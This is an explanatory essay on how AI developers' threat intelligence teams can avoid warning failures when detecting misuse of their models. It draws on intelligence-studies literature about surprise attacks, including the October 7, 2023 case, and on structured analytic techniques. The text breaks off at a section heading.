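# Avoiding warning failures in AI misuse threat intelligence

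## What is a warning failure?

Threat intelligence at an AI developer is the work of finding, investigating and explaining deliberate misuse of its models by particular people or groups. This misuse includes fraud, breaking into computer networks, propaganda campaigns, and spying on dissidents for a government. Developers such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, employ staff to do this work and publish some of the cases they find.

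A warning failure occurs when harm arrives and nobody gave notice that was early, clear and convincing enough to be useful. The term is used by scholars who study state intelligence services, which have long struggled with this problem, mostly over surprise attacks. AI misuse presents a similar problem because a new kind of misuse may begin with a few accounts that look unremarkable and reach a great many victims before it is obvious.

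### What a threat intelligence team does

A short public outline of the work, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, divides it into six steps:

1. Detect. Staff learn of concerning activity from detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources.
2. Investigate. Investigators review the activity to understand what the person was doing and by what methods.
3. Attribute. Where the evidence allows, they work out who is behind it.
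4. Disrupt. The company bans the accounts involved.
5. Strengthen. The team turns its findings into better automated detection, policies and product safeguards.
6. Share. When relevant, the company tells governments, other threat intelligence teams and the public.

Banning accounts ends one operation. A developer can also strengthen its safeguards to make similar operations harder to run, but only after someone has understood what the first one was.

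Most enforcement involves no investigation of this sort. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers, automated systems that label model use by known category, such as a type of misuse. Several run at once during a conversation, and together they must process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. When a classifier flags something, Anthropic can steer the model's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it. The company can also warn the user or close the account. Threat intelligence staff look for what Anthropic calls "patterns that our existing detection systems might miss". They compare unusual behaviour, such as a sudden spike in an account's activity, with typical account behaviour. They also check outside reports against the company's own records and watch the forums and messaging platforms where people who misuse models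 might talk.

The two kinds of work differ greatly in scale. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity over twelve months, chosen because there was enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques thoroughly. The larger figure covers bans for any reason and the smaller one only hacking, so dividing one by the other would be misleading. Still, a company can ban an account and learn very little about the person who held it.

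### Misuse that doubles

To illustrate the timing, suppose a new fraud pattern starts with 5 accounts and the number doubles every two weeks, so that after *t* weeks there are 5 × 2^(*t*/2) accounts. The right-hand column below shows the total misuse so far, counting each account as active for the whole two weeks until the next doubling.

| Weeks since first use | Accounts | Account-weeks of misuse so far |
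|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 30 |
| 8 | 80 | 150 |
| 12 | 320 | 630 |
| 16 | 1,280 | 2,550 |
| 20 | 5,120 | 10,230 |

Catching the fraud "before it scales" means catching it near the top of this table, while there are few enough accounts (20, for example, rather than 5,120) for one or two investigators to look at every one.

Detection lag is the time between the first use of a misuse pattern and the developer's recognition of it. Recognition means that a person understands that the accounts are connected and what they are for, so a classifier banning one of them for spam does not end the lag. Suppose a fraud starts with 5 accounts and the number doubles every two weeks. If someone at the company recognises the fraud after 12 weeks, 320 accounts are running it. Recognising it after 4 weeks would leave a sixteenth of the accounts to deal with and about a twentieth of the accumulated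 misuse. Delay after recognition is just as harmful. If the company understands the fraud after 12 weeks but takes four more to act, it faces 1,280 accounts.

Real misuse will not follow such a neat curve. Some patterns presumably die out at five accounts, and a team that chased every one of them would waste most of its time. The number of accounts is also not always the right measure. The number of targets would be a better measure for the state-sponsored espionage operation that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025, in which a single actor used Claude to try to infiltrate targets around the world with little human help.

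### Where warning breaks down

Noticing a danger is only part of warning someone about it. *(Re)defining Warning* (Proctor, 2023) reviews decades of American definitions and finds three recurring requirements: warning is a communication, it must arrive in time, and it must persuade. Cynthia Grabo, one of the earliest scholars of the subject, held that no warning exists until the policymaker has received it and knows they have received it. John Bird, once the senior US intelligence officer for warning, said that a warning that comes too late is not a warning.

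*Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) points out that scholars have not agreed on a definition of warning failure and that many use the term without defining it. A workable definition is harm that occurs without an effective warning because people failed at one or more of four steps: collecting the signs, understanding them, passing them on or acting on them. In the fraud example, the process could fail at any of these steps.

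- Collection. The accounts run through a channel whose records the developer does not keep, so nobody could have seen the pattern.
- Interpretation. The records exist, and reviewers take the 20 accounts for ordinary spam.
- Transmission. In week 4 one reviewer notices that the accounts resemble each other and writes a note, which never reaches an investigator.
- Response. The investigators have a sound case by week 6, their managers have other priorities, and the company does nothing until week 12.

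Other authors divide the process differently. *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* (Proctor, 2025) reviews a book of 16 case studies whose editors, Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie, use two categories. A Type A failure occurs when the intelligence service does not detect and communicate the threat, and a Type B failure occurs when policymakers do not act on the warning. Ikani uses three dimensions: analytical, process and political. Her analytical dimension covers both collection and interpretation, but the two are worth separating because they need different remedies. More data will not help a team that misreads the data it has. In 1992, a US government task force concluded that every major American warning failure of the previous five decades had come from an inability to combine and assess scattered information, not from a simple lack of information.

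In practice, the points at which warning can fail overlap. Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, attribute most warning failures to a combination of faulty assumptions, analytic missteps, obstacles to dissemination and policymakers' blindness. They find all four in Israel's failure before the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, and doubt that anyone can blame a failure on a single function.

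A warning that was given and ignored counts as a warning failure under the definition used here, but calling it one does not settle whose fault it was. Henry Kissinger reportedly told an intelligence officer, "You warned me, but you did not convince me", which puts the burden on the person who warns. Grønning and Stenslie think there are limits to how far intelligence services are responsible for persuading anyone. Davis (2003), a veteran CIA analyst, reads the public record before the attacks of September 11, 2001 as showing that intelligence officers gave a general warning and that officials received and believed it. The government still did not take protective measures to match. For Davis, whether intelligence failed there depends on the standard one sets. By the definition used here, it was a warning failure at the point of response. Identifying where the process broke down also matters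 because, Ikani argues, calling the whole process a failure when detection and communication both worked invites scapegoating and reform of the wrong part.

Failure also comes in degrees. Ikani grades warning on a five-point scale from full success to complete failure, and a process may do well on one dimension and badly on another. A developer that recognised and accurately understood the fraud in week 12, and stopped it before week 20, would score somewhere in the middle. Ikani grades the warning regardless of the outcome. She counts the American warning about Ukraine as a success because intelligence agencies told the White House that Russia could invade in February 2022 and the administration accepted this, even though the invasion went ahead.

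### Strategic and tactical warning

Strategic warning is notice that a kind of threat is growing, without a specific time, place or actor, such as "Fraud groups are starting to use models in this way." Tactical warning is notice of a particular act, with enough detail to respond, such as "These 20 accounts are running this fraud now."

Strategic and tactical warning have also been defined in other ways. During the Cold War, Proctor reports, strategic warning was what intelligence might provide before an attack, and tactical warning was notice, at any point between launch and impact, that the enemy had already begun one. Later writers distinguished them by time, with strategic warning covering months to years and tactical warning covering days to weeks. Others have distinguished them by the resources available to meet the threat, or by the seniority of the person receiving the warning. The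 definitions above follow Davis, who distinguishes them mainly by how specific the warning is. They suit AI misuse better than definitions based on time, because a pattern that doubles every fortnight can go from negligible to serious well within what a defence ministry would consider the short term.

Davis compares a government to a homeowner who cannot know when a burglar will come. Good lights and locks deter some burglars and stop others, and an alarm limits what the rest can take. Deciding to buy them is the response to a strategic warning. He thinks tactical surprise can become rarer but will never disappear, so the purpose of warning should be to limit damage rather than to achieve a perfect record of prediction. The comparison also fits AI misuse. No developer will recognise every new fraud when it involves only five accounts, but a developer that saw the need beforehand may have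 reviewers who know the field and detection tools they can adapt quickly.

It is debatable how much strategic warning achieves by itself. The political scientist Erik Dahl has argued that detailed tactical warning, rather than strategic warning, prevents attacks if decision-makers are receptive, and Proctor finds nothing in the 16 case studies to contradict him. In one case, which concerns the sale of a private company to a Russia-connected firm, the two kinds of warning worked together. General warnings about such purchases had earlier led to a legal framework, which officials used to act on specific warnings when they came.

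### How far the analogy with states holds

Nearly all of this thinking about warning failures comes from governments watching other governments and armed groups. An AI company is not a government and is not at war, but three features of the problem still apply to it.

Davis notes that attackers learn from past attempts just as defenders do, and that even small innovations in how they attack make surprise more likely. Determined actors likewise keep testing Claude's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

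The signs are ambiguous. An account that drafts hundreds of polite messages about overdue payments may belong to a fraudster or to a debt collector. Signs can also become less informative over time. Across 832 accounts, Anthropic found that the least skilled actors used about 16 attack techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Counting techniques was once a common way to judge how dangerous someone was, but it is now of little use.

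Davis writes that officials who receive a good tactical warning may still put off acting on it because other business distracts them, they remember earlier warnings that came to nothing, or precautions are expensive. A developer's staff also have limited attention. The 11.4 million bans of early 2026 average roughly 440,000 a week, and staff could miss the fraud in its fourth week because it consists of only 20 accounts.

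The differences are at least as important. A state usually has to infer a rival's intentions from outside, since hostile leaders keep their deliberations secret. A developer sees activity on its own service directly, and the requests may show what the user is trying to do. Collection should therefore be its smallest problem, though there are gaps. Some business customers insist that the developer keep none of their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an arrangement in which such customers can hold the records in their own cloud accounts and have automated flags go to their own staff, with no review by Anthropic employees. The same announcement explains that records matter because sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, and checking each exchange separately and then discarding it will not reveal the connection.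 Anthropic had earlier introduced 30-day retention for this reason. If data are kept for only 30 days, an investigator who spots the invented fraud in week 12 can look back only to about week 8, when 80 accounts were already running it.

A developer also sees only what happens on its own service. Threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes, and sometimes involves more than one AI model. In a fraud case, the developer may see someone write the messages but never learn who paid.

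An intelligence service can concentrate on a fairly short list of hostile governments and groups, while a developer has to pick out a few bad actors among millions of users, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Its mistakes also affect its own customers. Anthropic counted 398,000 appeals against bans in the first half of 2026, of which 42,000 succeeded.

The last difference is that a developer can cut off access at once, while a government that receives a warning may have to mobilise troops, at great expense and with some risk of provoking the war it fears. This makes it much easier for a developer to respond to a tactical warning, at least for accounts it has already identified, although someone it has banned may try to open new ones. The developer has less of an advantage in responding to a strategic warning, because a new classifier or a product change takes people and money away from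 other work. Somebody has to persuade the managers who control them, perhaps when the only evidence is 20 accounts.

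## Why are intelligence services surprised?

Surprise attacks often succeed even though somebody warned of them, as Dahl points out in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013). Scholars have argued since the 1960s about why the warnings do so little good. Some think analysts cannot pick the useful reports out of a mass of useless ones. Others blame leaders who will not listen or agencies that do not share what they know. A few, including Dahl, doubt that the information was good enough. The disagreement matters to an AI developer deciding what to fix, because each explanation suggests a different fix.

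### Pearl Harbor and the noise

Roberta Wohlstetter gave the classic answer in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), a study of Japan's attack on the American fleet in Hawaii on December 7, 1941. In the autumn of 1941, American codebreakers decoded a diplomatic message in which Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report where in the harbour the warships lay. The purpose of the request became obvious only after the attack, because Tokyo had asked for reports on ships in other ports too, and most American officials expected Japan to strike in South-East Asia. Wohlstetter called the messages that pointed to the attack "signals" and the irrelevant or misleading ones "noise". She concluded that the Americans had enough signals but could not pick them out. In the fraud example, the 20 accounts are the signal, and everything else on the developer's service is noise.

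Dahl thinks Wohlstetter was wrong about Pearl Harbor. According to a summary by Burkett (2017), a member of the CIA's history staff, Dahl argues that the Americans had not collected enough specific intelligence to give tactical warning, so there was no decisive signal to find. The diplomatic messages pointed to a coming break with the United States but did not mention a fleet sailing for Hawaii. Even if analysts had picked out every relevant message, the Americans would probably have had good reason to patrol more widely around the islands but would not have known the day of the attack.

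### 1973 and the people in charge

On October 6, 1973, the Jewish holiday of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Israeli military intelligence had watched their armies gather but judged war unlikely, because its officers believed that Arab states would not start a war while they had no hope of defeating Israel's army. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, went to war anyway, for a limited gain that he could use in negotiations. Israelis later called the officers' belief "the conception." It is an example of a prevailing assumption, a shared belief about what an adversary can or wants to do that shapes how people interpret new evidence.

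Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argued that intelligence failures are inevitable because the evidence is ambiguous, judgements about it conflict, and the reforms that follow each disaster decay. He also thought that the major failures came mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and much less from analysts who missed the relevant data. If so, nobody can neatly separate an intelligence failure from a policy failure.

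One of Betts's comparisons shows why he distrusted simple remedies. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American decision-makers were surprised partly because they paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to considered analysis. In October 1973, officials made largely the opposite mistake, disregarding fresh warning signs because these contradicted finished assessments that played down the chance of war. A rule telling officials to trust raw reports over finished analysis would have helped in 1973 but hurt in 1974.

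Betts also had little hope for reorganisation. After the 1973 war, Israeli reformers' proposals included a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister, a stronger research department in the Foreign Ministry and a central unit for evaluating intelligence. Betts noted that the United States already had a counterpart to each proposal, and American intelligence had also missed the war.

This is a strong argument against expecting any reform to end surprise, but a weaker one against reform itself, because reform might still reduce the number of failures.

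### 9/11 and the gaps between agencies

Reformers are more optimistic because they blame the way agencies work, which people can change. Amy Zegart argued in *Spying Blind* (2007) that the CIA and the FBI had failed to adapt to terrorism after the Cold War, and that their structure and incentives kept them from using the information they had before al-Qaeda's attacks of September 11, 2001.

Two episodes illustrate her point. In January 2000 the CIA followed Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, to a meeting in Malaysia and learned that he held an American visa. The agency did not put him on a watchlist until August 2001, when he was already living in the United States. He became one of the September 11 hijackers. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote a memo suggesting that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. The headquarters managers he addressed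 it to did not see it until after the attacks.

Both are failures to pass on information, as in the invented case where a reviewer's note about 20 similar accounts never reaches an investigator. Dahl does not deny that such gaps existed, but his main argument is that officials had strategic warning of an attack and lacked the specific information they needed to act in time. Sharing al-Mihdhar's name earlier would have given the FBI a person to look for. The name alone would not have revealed his plans, although finding him might have.

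### Precise warning and willing listeners

Ariel Levite, an Israeli scholar, raised a similar doubt about collection before Dahl did. He argued that accurate signals may never have been available, and that people who already know the outcome are too willing to treat any report that resembles it as a signal that others missed.

Dahl's main contribution was to compare failures with successes. Reinhold, who reviewed the book for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, thought Dahl's most persuasive comparison was between Pearl Harbor and the Battle of Midway six months later. By June 1942 the US Navy could read enough of Japan's naval code to learn where the Japanese fleet would strike and roughly when. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, believed his codebreakers and had aircraft carriers waiting.

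In terrorism cases, too, Dahl found that success was associated with precise tactical intelligence and decision-makers who were receptive to it. He found no sign that it depended on a brilliant analyst assembling scattered clues. In 1993 the FBI stopped a plot to bomb landmarks in New York because it had specific information from inside the group and the World Trade Center bombing a few months earlier had made officials take such threats seriously. Before al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998, intelligence officials knew that the group was hostile but lacked a warning specific enough to make decision-makers act.

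The finding has weaknesses. Reinhold considers Dahl's nine shorter case studies cursory. The one on the 1973 war covers only why the Americans failed to foresee it. It omits whether Israeli leaders were receptive to warnings, which was the evidence most needed to test the theory. Burkett objects that when policymakers reject a warning, Dahl blames the intelligence service and infers that the warning was not clear or specific enough. If Burkett has read him correctly, the theory is hard to disprove, because any warning that leaders reject is afterward classed as imprecise.

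Even so, Dahl's emphasis on precision should encourage AI developers, who can see much of what their users ask for.

### October 7, 2023

Hamas-led fighters from Gaza attacked southern Israel on October 7, 2023, killing about 1,200 people and taking 251 hostages. The attack surprised the Israelis even though they had studied 1973 for half a century and had built safeguards against repeating it.

The public record combines official findings with journalism. In February 2025 the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) released summaries of its own inquiries. *The verdict is clear* (Shoval, 2025) gives the total as 77 reports by 238 investigators, and relays the criticism that the chief of staff was in effect investigating himself. In November 2025 a panel of experts under the retired general Sami Turgeman assessed the quality of 25 of the inquiries and drew its own conclusions about the causes. Both sets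 of findings are official, but most of what is known about who read Hamas's plan, how officers treated the people who took it seriously and what commanders discussed on the last night comes from the press, sometimes from leaked testimony.

*IDF admits grave failures ahead of October 7 Hamas attacks* (Krämer, 2025) reports that, according to the IDF's inquiry, Hamas began discussing a large attack after the 2014 Gaza war. Yahya Sinwar, who became Hamas's leader in Gaza in 2017, was the main author of the plan, which the Israelis called "Jericho Wall". It involved a surprise attack on the army division stationed around Gaza and taking hostages. Hamas considered carrying it out in May 2021.

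According to a press account, ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*, Israeli intelligence found a rather conceptual version of Hamas's attack plan in 2018 and obtained a detailed, operational one in May 2022. Most of the senior officers who discussed it thought it was a framework for building up Hamas's forces, something the group aspired to but could not yet do. The army's Southern Command had planned for, at worst, six to eight breaches of the border and several dozen attackers. On October 7, thousands of attackers crossed at more than 100 points.

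The army's Operations Directorate discussed the plan twice in 2022 and took no further action. In a document of about 60 pages that November, Southern Command gave one page to the possibility of a large attack above ground, which it called a "raid". Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, has said that he first heard of the plan after the war began. Some officers who reviewed the plan in 2023 did not know that intelligence had found its core five years earlier.

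Accounts differ on whether the plan reached the political leadership. According to the ynetnews account, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu learned of it in 2018. Bergman and Robovitch (2026), in an investigation for ynet, also report that it reached him, which contradicts his own 55-page version of events. Earlier press reports said that nobody had passed it to the political leadership.

The prevailing assumption was that Israel had deterred Hamas and that the group preferred governing Gaza to fighting. Halevi said that Hamas had worked hard to encourage this belief (The Jerusalem Post, *Former IDF chief*, 2026). The IDF's inquiry found that nobody had discussed the question "what if we're wrong?" When the army released its findings, a military official told journalists, "We did not even imagine such a scenario" (Sasipornkarn, *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack*,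 2025), although the army had held a detailed description of one for more than a year.

The assumption also affected what intelligence Israel collected. Halevi said the army's priorities were Iran, then Hezbollah, the armed group in Lebanon, and then Hamas. Hanauer and Connell report that officials moved intelligence resources away from Gaza to match. *The New York Times* reported that Israel had stopped listening to Hamas's hand-held radios about a year before the attack. Much of the remaining effort went into watching Hamas's estimated 15,000 rockets.

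In July 2023 a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for Israeli military intelligence, warned that a recent Hamas exercise closely followed the group's Jericho Wall attack plan and that Hamas was building the capacity to carry it out. *Haaretz* and *The New York Times* reported her warnings that November. She persisted, and according to Israeli media the Gaza Division then prepared a document about a possible large invasion in which Hamas would take up to 250 hostages. Hanauer and Connell quote an email she wrote in late September or early October: "It is no longer a plan only on paper".

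The division's intelligence officer called her warning a "completely imaginary scenario" and put off discussing it until after the holiday of Sukkot, according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer* (2026). Hamas attacked on the festival that closes the holiday. According to testimony reported by ynetnews, two or three junior officers like her also believed that Hamas could execute the plan. The Turgeman panel confirmed that the women who watched the border through cameras had noticed signs of enemy activity well before the war. The head of the army's devil's advocate unit, whose job was to challenge prevailing judgements, reportedly also sent warnings.

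Late on October 6, the night before the attack, the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, reportedly learned that a large number of Israeli SIM cards had become active in Gaza. The same thing had happened during earlier Hamas exercises. Senior officers took it seriously enough to go to their headquarters, and Halevi joined a consultation at about four in the morning. They reportedly put the air force and navy on somewhat higher alert but left the ground forces as they were, because Hamas might have spotted troops moving. The head of military intelligence, who was on holiday, rejected a request for an assessment meeting, according to a press report relayed by Israel National News. Netanyahu's military secretary heard about the situation at 6:15, 15 minutes before the attack.

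The Turgeman panel named six causes, listed in a summary published by Israel National News:

1. The army's idea of the threat from Hamas did not match reality.
2. Intelligence officers understood the threat poorly and did not give sufficient warning.
3. The army did not engage with the Jericho Wall plan.
4. Its organisational and operational culture was flawed.
5. There was a lasting gap between the threats the army defined and what it prepared to do about them.
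6. Commanders made poor decisions and deployed forces badly on the night.

The panel stressed that the surprise did not come from a lack of intelligence. *'Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness'* (Lappin, 2025) quotes the official summary's finding that proper analysis of what units had already collected "could and should have led to an alert". According to i24NEWS, the panel counted the information that came in during the final night as part of that intelligence.

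The panel examined only the army, not its dealings with political leaders or other agencies, so the absence of politicians from its list is not evidence that they were blameless. It also found that the army had not yet adequately investigated how it handled Jericho Wall, so it could name the neglect of the plan as a cause but not fully explain it. Another retired general, Roni Numa, was still investigating that neglect when he spoke about it publicly in July 2026, according to Israel National News' *This is how the intelligence failure happened* (2026). A state commission with wider powers may follow. On November 25, 2026, Israel's parliament gave preliminary approval, by 65 votes to 50, to a bill that would create one, according to The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026).

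### How well the explanations fit

Noise explains the failure on the night before the attack better than the failure over the previous year. Hamas held exercises regularly, and SIM cards had been activated before without an attack. But officers had already found the attack plan, named it and held meetings about it, so better filtering would only have given them a document they already had. A sergeant had also told them that Hamas was rehearsing the plan.

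Betts wrote about authorities who hear correct estimates and reject them. His account closely fits the dismissal of the warnings, except that here a lieutenant colonel rejected the estimate and the chief of staff apparently never heard it. The psychology that Betts attributes to leaders can stop a warning at any level where someone decides whether to pass it on. Hanauer and Connell nonetheless hold top leaders mainly responsible. They blame civilian leaders for prioritising other threats, and defence and intelligence chiefs for failing to challenge their own preconceptions.

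Reformers can point to many organisational failures. A new chief of staff toured Southern Command without anyone mentioning Hamas's attack plan, and officers evaluated the 2022 version without knowing about the 2018 one. Sources familiar with the testimony to Numa told ynetnews that senior commanders might have obtained more troops for the border if they had known how long Hamas had been developing the plan. Attaching a record of earlier findings to each new one would have been an easy remedy.

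But Israel had already tried organisational remedies. Besides the devil's advocate unit, it had a procedure that let people of any rank bring dissenting opinions to senior officers. In September 2023 the army also set up "red teams" to question its assumptions about Hamas, but they largely agreed with the prevailing view. Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, thinks the patterns of 1973 returned, including groupthink and contempt for the enemy. This supports Betts's point that reforms decay. Another example is the United States, which abolished its senior post for warning in 2011.

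Dahl's explanation is the hardest to judge. The sergeant could describe what Hamas would do but not when, so by Dahl's standard she had given less than a full tactical warning. Her superiors were not receptive either. Dahl would predict failure with both of his conditions missing, but we cannot tell from this case which mattered more. There is evidence against blaming collection alone, since the Turgeman panel thought the information was good enough for an alert and several useful precautions did not require a date. For example, commanders could have kept more companies on the border for months, as they might have done for any threat they considered real.

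Collection and interpretation were also harder to separate than the academic debate implies. Israel listened to Hamas less because it had already decided that Hamas mattered less, so it collected less of the evidence that could have proved that assumption wrong. Numa was shocked to find serious people who believed that speech-to-text software could replace Arabic specialists. Such software can transcribe a conversation, but someone still has to understand what the speakers mean.

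The political scientist Michael Handel called another trap the risk paradox. The riskier an attack looks for the attacker, the less the defender expects it, and so the less risky it becomes. Hamas was far weaker than Israel, and its plan looked beyond its abilities. AI developers could make the same mistake about someone who posts a plan for an ambitious fraud on a public forum. Reviewers may correctly judge that the author lacks the skill and money, but it could still be a mistake to stop watching, particularly when a model can supply some of the skill.

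A mistaken assumption that nobody seriously tested explains more of this case than the other factors do. It shaped what intelligence Israel collected, how officers read the plan and whether they passed on the sergeant's warning. Organisational barriers then kept the few people who doubted the assumption from overturning it. A developer learning from this case would start by writing down what it believes its adversaries cannot or will not do and deciding which observations would change its mind.

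### The warning paradox

The sergeant's superiors may have had another reason to doubt her. According to some press reports, Hamas originally planned its assault for the eve of Passover in April 2023. Its leaders called off the attack when they saw Israel redeploy its forces, because they feared that someone had informed on them. When no attack came, the Israelis reportedly treated the episode as a false alarm.

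In the warning paradox, a correct warning leads the defender to take precautions, and the attacker sees them and gives up. The warning then looks mistaken, and the person who gave it loses credibility despite having been right. Avi Shlaim, a historian who wrote about the 1973 Yom Kippur War and is quoted by Richard Betts, observed that an intelligence service may succeed by making its own prediction false.

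The Passover story is uncertain, however. ynetnews also reports that Hamas came close to launching its plan at least twice, around the spring holidays of 2022 and 2023, but that Israeli intelligence did not identify this at the time. If Israel did not know of an attack, it is unclear why it moved its forces. It may have had a vaguer warning, or other reasons, and deterred Hamas by accident. Both accounts come from the press, and no official finding has settled the matter.

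The damage to credibility is easier to document for 1973. Israeli commanders rated the probability of war higher in May of that year than in October. David Elazar, then chief of staff, took the danger in May more seriously than his intelligence officers did, and no war came. Betts, citing Handel, reports that Elazar later complained that he could no longer argue effectively against those officers. In October he was right but could not persuade his colleagues. He would have lost the same credibility whether his warning in May was wrong or had prevented an Egyptian attack.

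AI developers are somewhat better placed than intelligence services to show that they acted correctly. If investigators ban 20 accounts in the fourth week of a fraud, they can use their records to show what those accounts were doing. But they cannot show how much the fraud would have grown. A manager may reasonably ask whether banning 20 accounts was worth a month of work, and the answer depends on how many accounts there would have been by week 20 without the ban.

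### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Anyone who reads about the SIM cards now knows what they meant, but the officers on duty knew that SIM cards had also been activated before exercises. Suppose a sign always appears on the night before an attack and also appears on 2 per cent of ordinary nights. In 1,000 nights with one attack, the duty officer will see the sign about 21 times, and about 20 of those will be false alarms. An inquiry that examines only the night before the attack will find a clear sign that the officer failed to act on.

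The numbers are invented, but every study of failures alone has this defect. It can establish that a sign came before the disaster, but not how often the same sign appeared without a disaster following. An officer would need to know that to use the sign.

A record of usually being right is no better as a guide. Betts retells a story about a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950. People came to him each year predicting war, and he was said to have boasted, "I denied it each time. I was only wrong twice." He would have been right nearly every year but missed both world wars.

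Studying only failures also makes it easy to blame whatever they have in common. *Constructing Cassandra* (2013), by Milo Jones and Philippe Silberzahn, attributes four CIA failures to the agency's identity and culture and sets its successes aside as "nonevents". Burkett objects that they never examine why the same supposed defects did not prevent the successes. If the agency had the same culture when it succeeded, culture cannot be the whole explanation for its failures. The same caution applies to October 7, because officers in many armies dismiss junior colleagues' alarming theories, and most of those theories are presumably wrong.

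Dahl's work is partly a response to this problem. An appendix to his book lists 227 unsuccessful plots and attacks against American targets between 1987 and 2012, which other researchers can compare with the disasters. But his successes have a selection problem too. A plot that ends in arrests produces a public record, and arrests usually require precise information about particular people. When attackers see extra guards and give up, there may be no record. A collection of known successes will therefore tend to overrepresent tactical warning relative to the general precautions that a strategic warning can prompt. Dahl's finding may well still hold, but the 227 cases probably overstate it.

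Unlike historians of surprise attacks, an AI company has records of the misuse that came to nothing, so it can check how often an apparent warning sign was followed by serious misuse. After discovering a large fraud, investigators could take every group of similar accounts that appeared in the same month as the fraud's first 20 accounts, save the records before they expire, and count how many of those groups grew. Without that count, they will be tempted to look back at the first 20 accounts and conclude that the resemblance between them was an obvious sign.

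## Do structured analytic techniques improve accuracy?

A structured analytic technique is a step-by-step procedure meant to make an analyst's reasoning explicit and less biased. Intelligence services adopted many of these techniques after the failures of the early 2000s, hoping that analysts who wrote down their reasoning would notice when they were relying on an assumption instead of evidence. An AI developer might want its investigators to use them for the same reason. Researchers have compared people who used one of the best-known techniques, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), with people who did not, and have found little or no gain in accuracy.

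### How the techniques became mandatory

Two CIA veterans, Jack Davis and Richards Heuer, did much to develop the techniques. Heuer, who devised analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), thought that analysts often accept a hypothesis because some evidence supports it, and do not lower their confidence enough when that evidence turns out to be bad. Psychologists count both habits as forms of confirmation bias. According to *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), the techniques were largely optional until after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons.

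The Iraq error was a false alarm. American agencies judged in 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but nobody found the stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. Some of the most important evidence came from an informant code-named Curveball. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) recounts that he had invented his story of working on Iraq's biological weapons. Confirmation bias became a popular explanation for the mistake.

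In December 2004 the US Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques, then called "alternative analysis". Britain and other Western countries made similar reforms. The same techniques were supposed to keep agencies from missing attacks and from reporting weapons that did not exist.

Hardly anyone had tested this when the Act passed. Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, compared analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) with less formal approaches in a January 2000 paper and found significant advantages, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006). Cheikes, Brown and colleagues reported another early experiment in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004), only two months before the Act passed. Yet Heuer calls ACH a "surprisingly effective, proven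 process" in his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. A 2009 US government manual also declared ACH highly effective for large amounts of data, but Mandel and colleagues point out that the manual cites no evidence for this. They think the services adopted most techniques because the techniques looked sensible and seemed better than nothing.

*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a report by the American policy institute RAND, concluded that the agencies afterwards promoted the techniques strongly but made little effort to find out whether they improved analysis. The law did not make everyone use the techniques either. Stephen Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, surveyed 80 analysts at one American agency, and one in three reported never using them. Use was related to training and to how valuable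 the analysts thought the techniques were, but not significantly to time pressure.

### How ACH works

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) sets out the eight steps that trainers at a British intelligence organisation taught. To illustrate these steps, suppose a reviewer at an AI developer has found 20 similar accounts drafting messages about overdue payments.

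1. List all the possible hypotheses, worded so that only one can be true. The accounts might belong to a fraud group, a debt-collection firm or unrelated small businesses.
2. List the relevant evidence, including assumptions and the absence of things one would expect to see. For example, the accounts all opened in the same week, and the messages are polite.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses as columns and the evidence as rows. Take one row at a time and rate how consistent that item is with each hypothesis. Opening in the same week is consistent with a fraud group or a firm, but not with unrelated businesses.
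4. Delete evidence that does not help to tell the hypotheses apart, and consider whether to add or combine hypotheses. Polite wording is consistent with all three, so that row goes.
5. Add up the inconsistent ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the lowest total is tentatively the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items were wrong or had another meaning.
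7. Report the conclusion, with the relative likelihood of every hypothesis and the reasons for rejecting the losers.
8. List indicators, future events that would make the conclusion more or less likely to be correct.

Much of this is sensible. A reviewer who assumes the accounts are ordinary spam has to write down what else they could be, and working along the rows shows that polite messages don't help to choose between the explanations. The problems are mostly in step 5.

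### Only inconsistency counts

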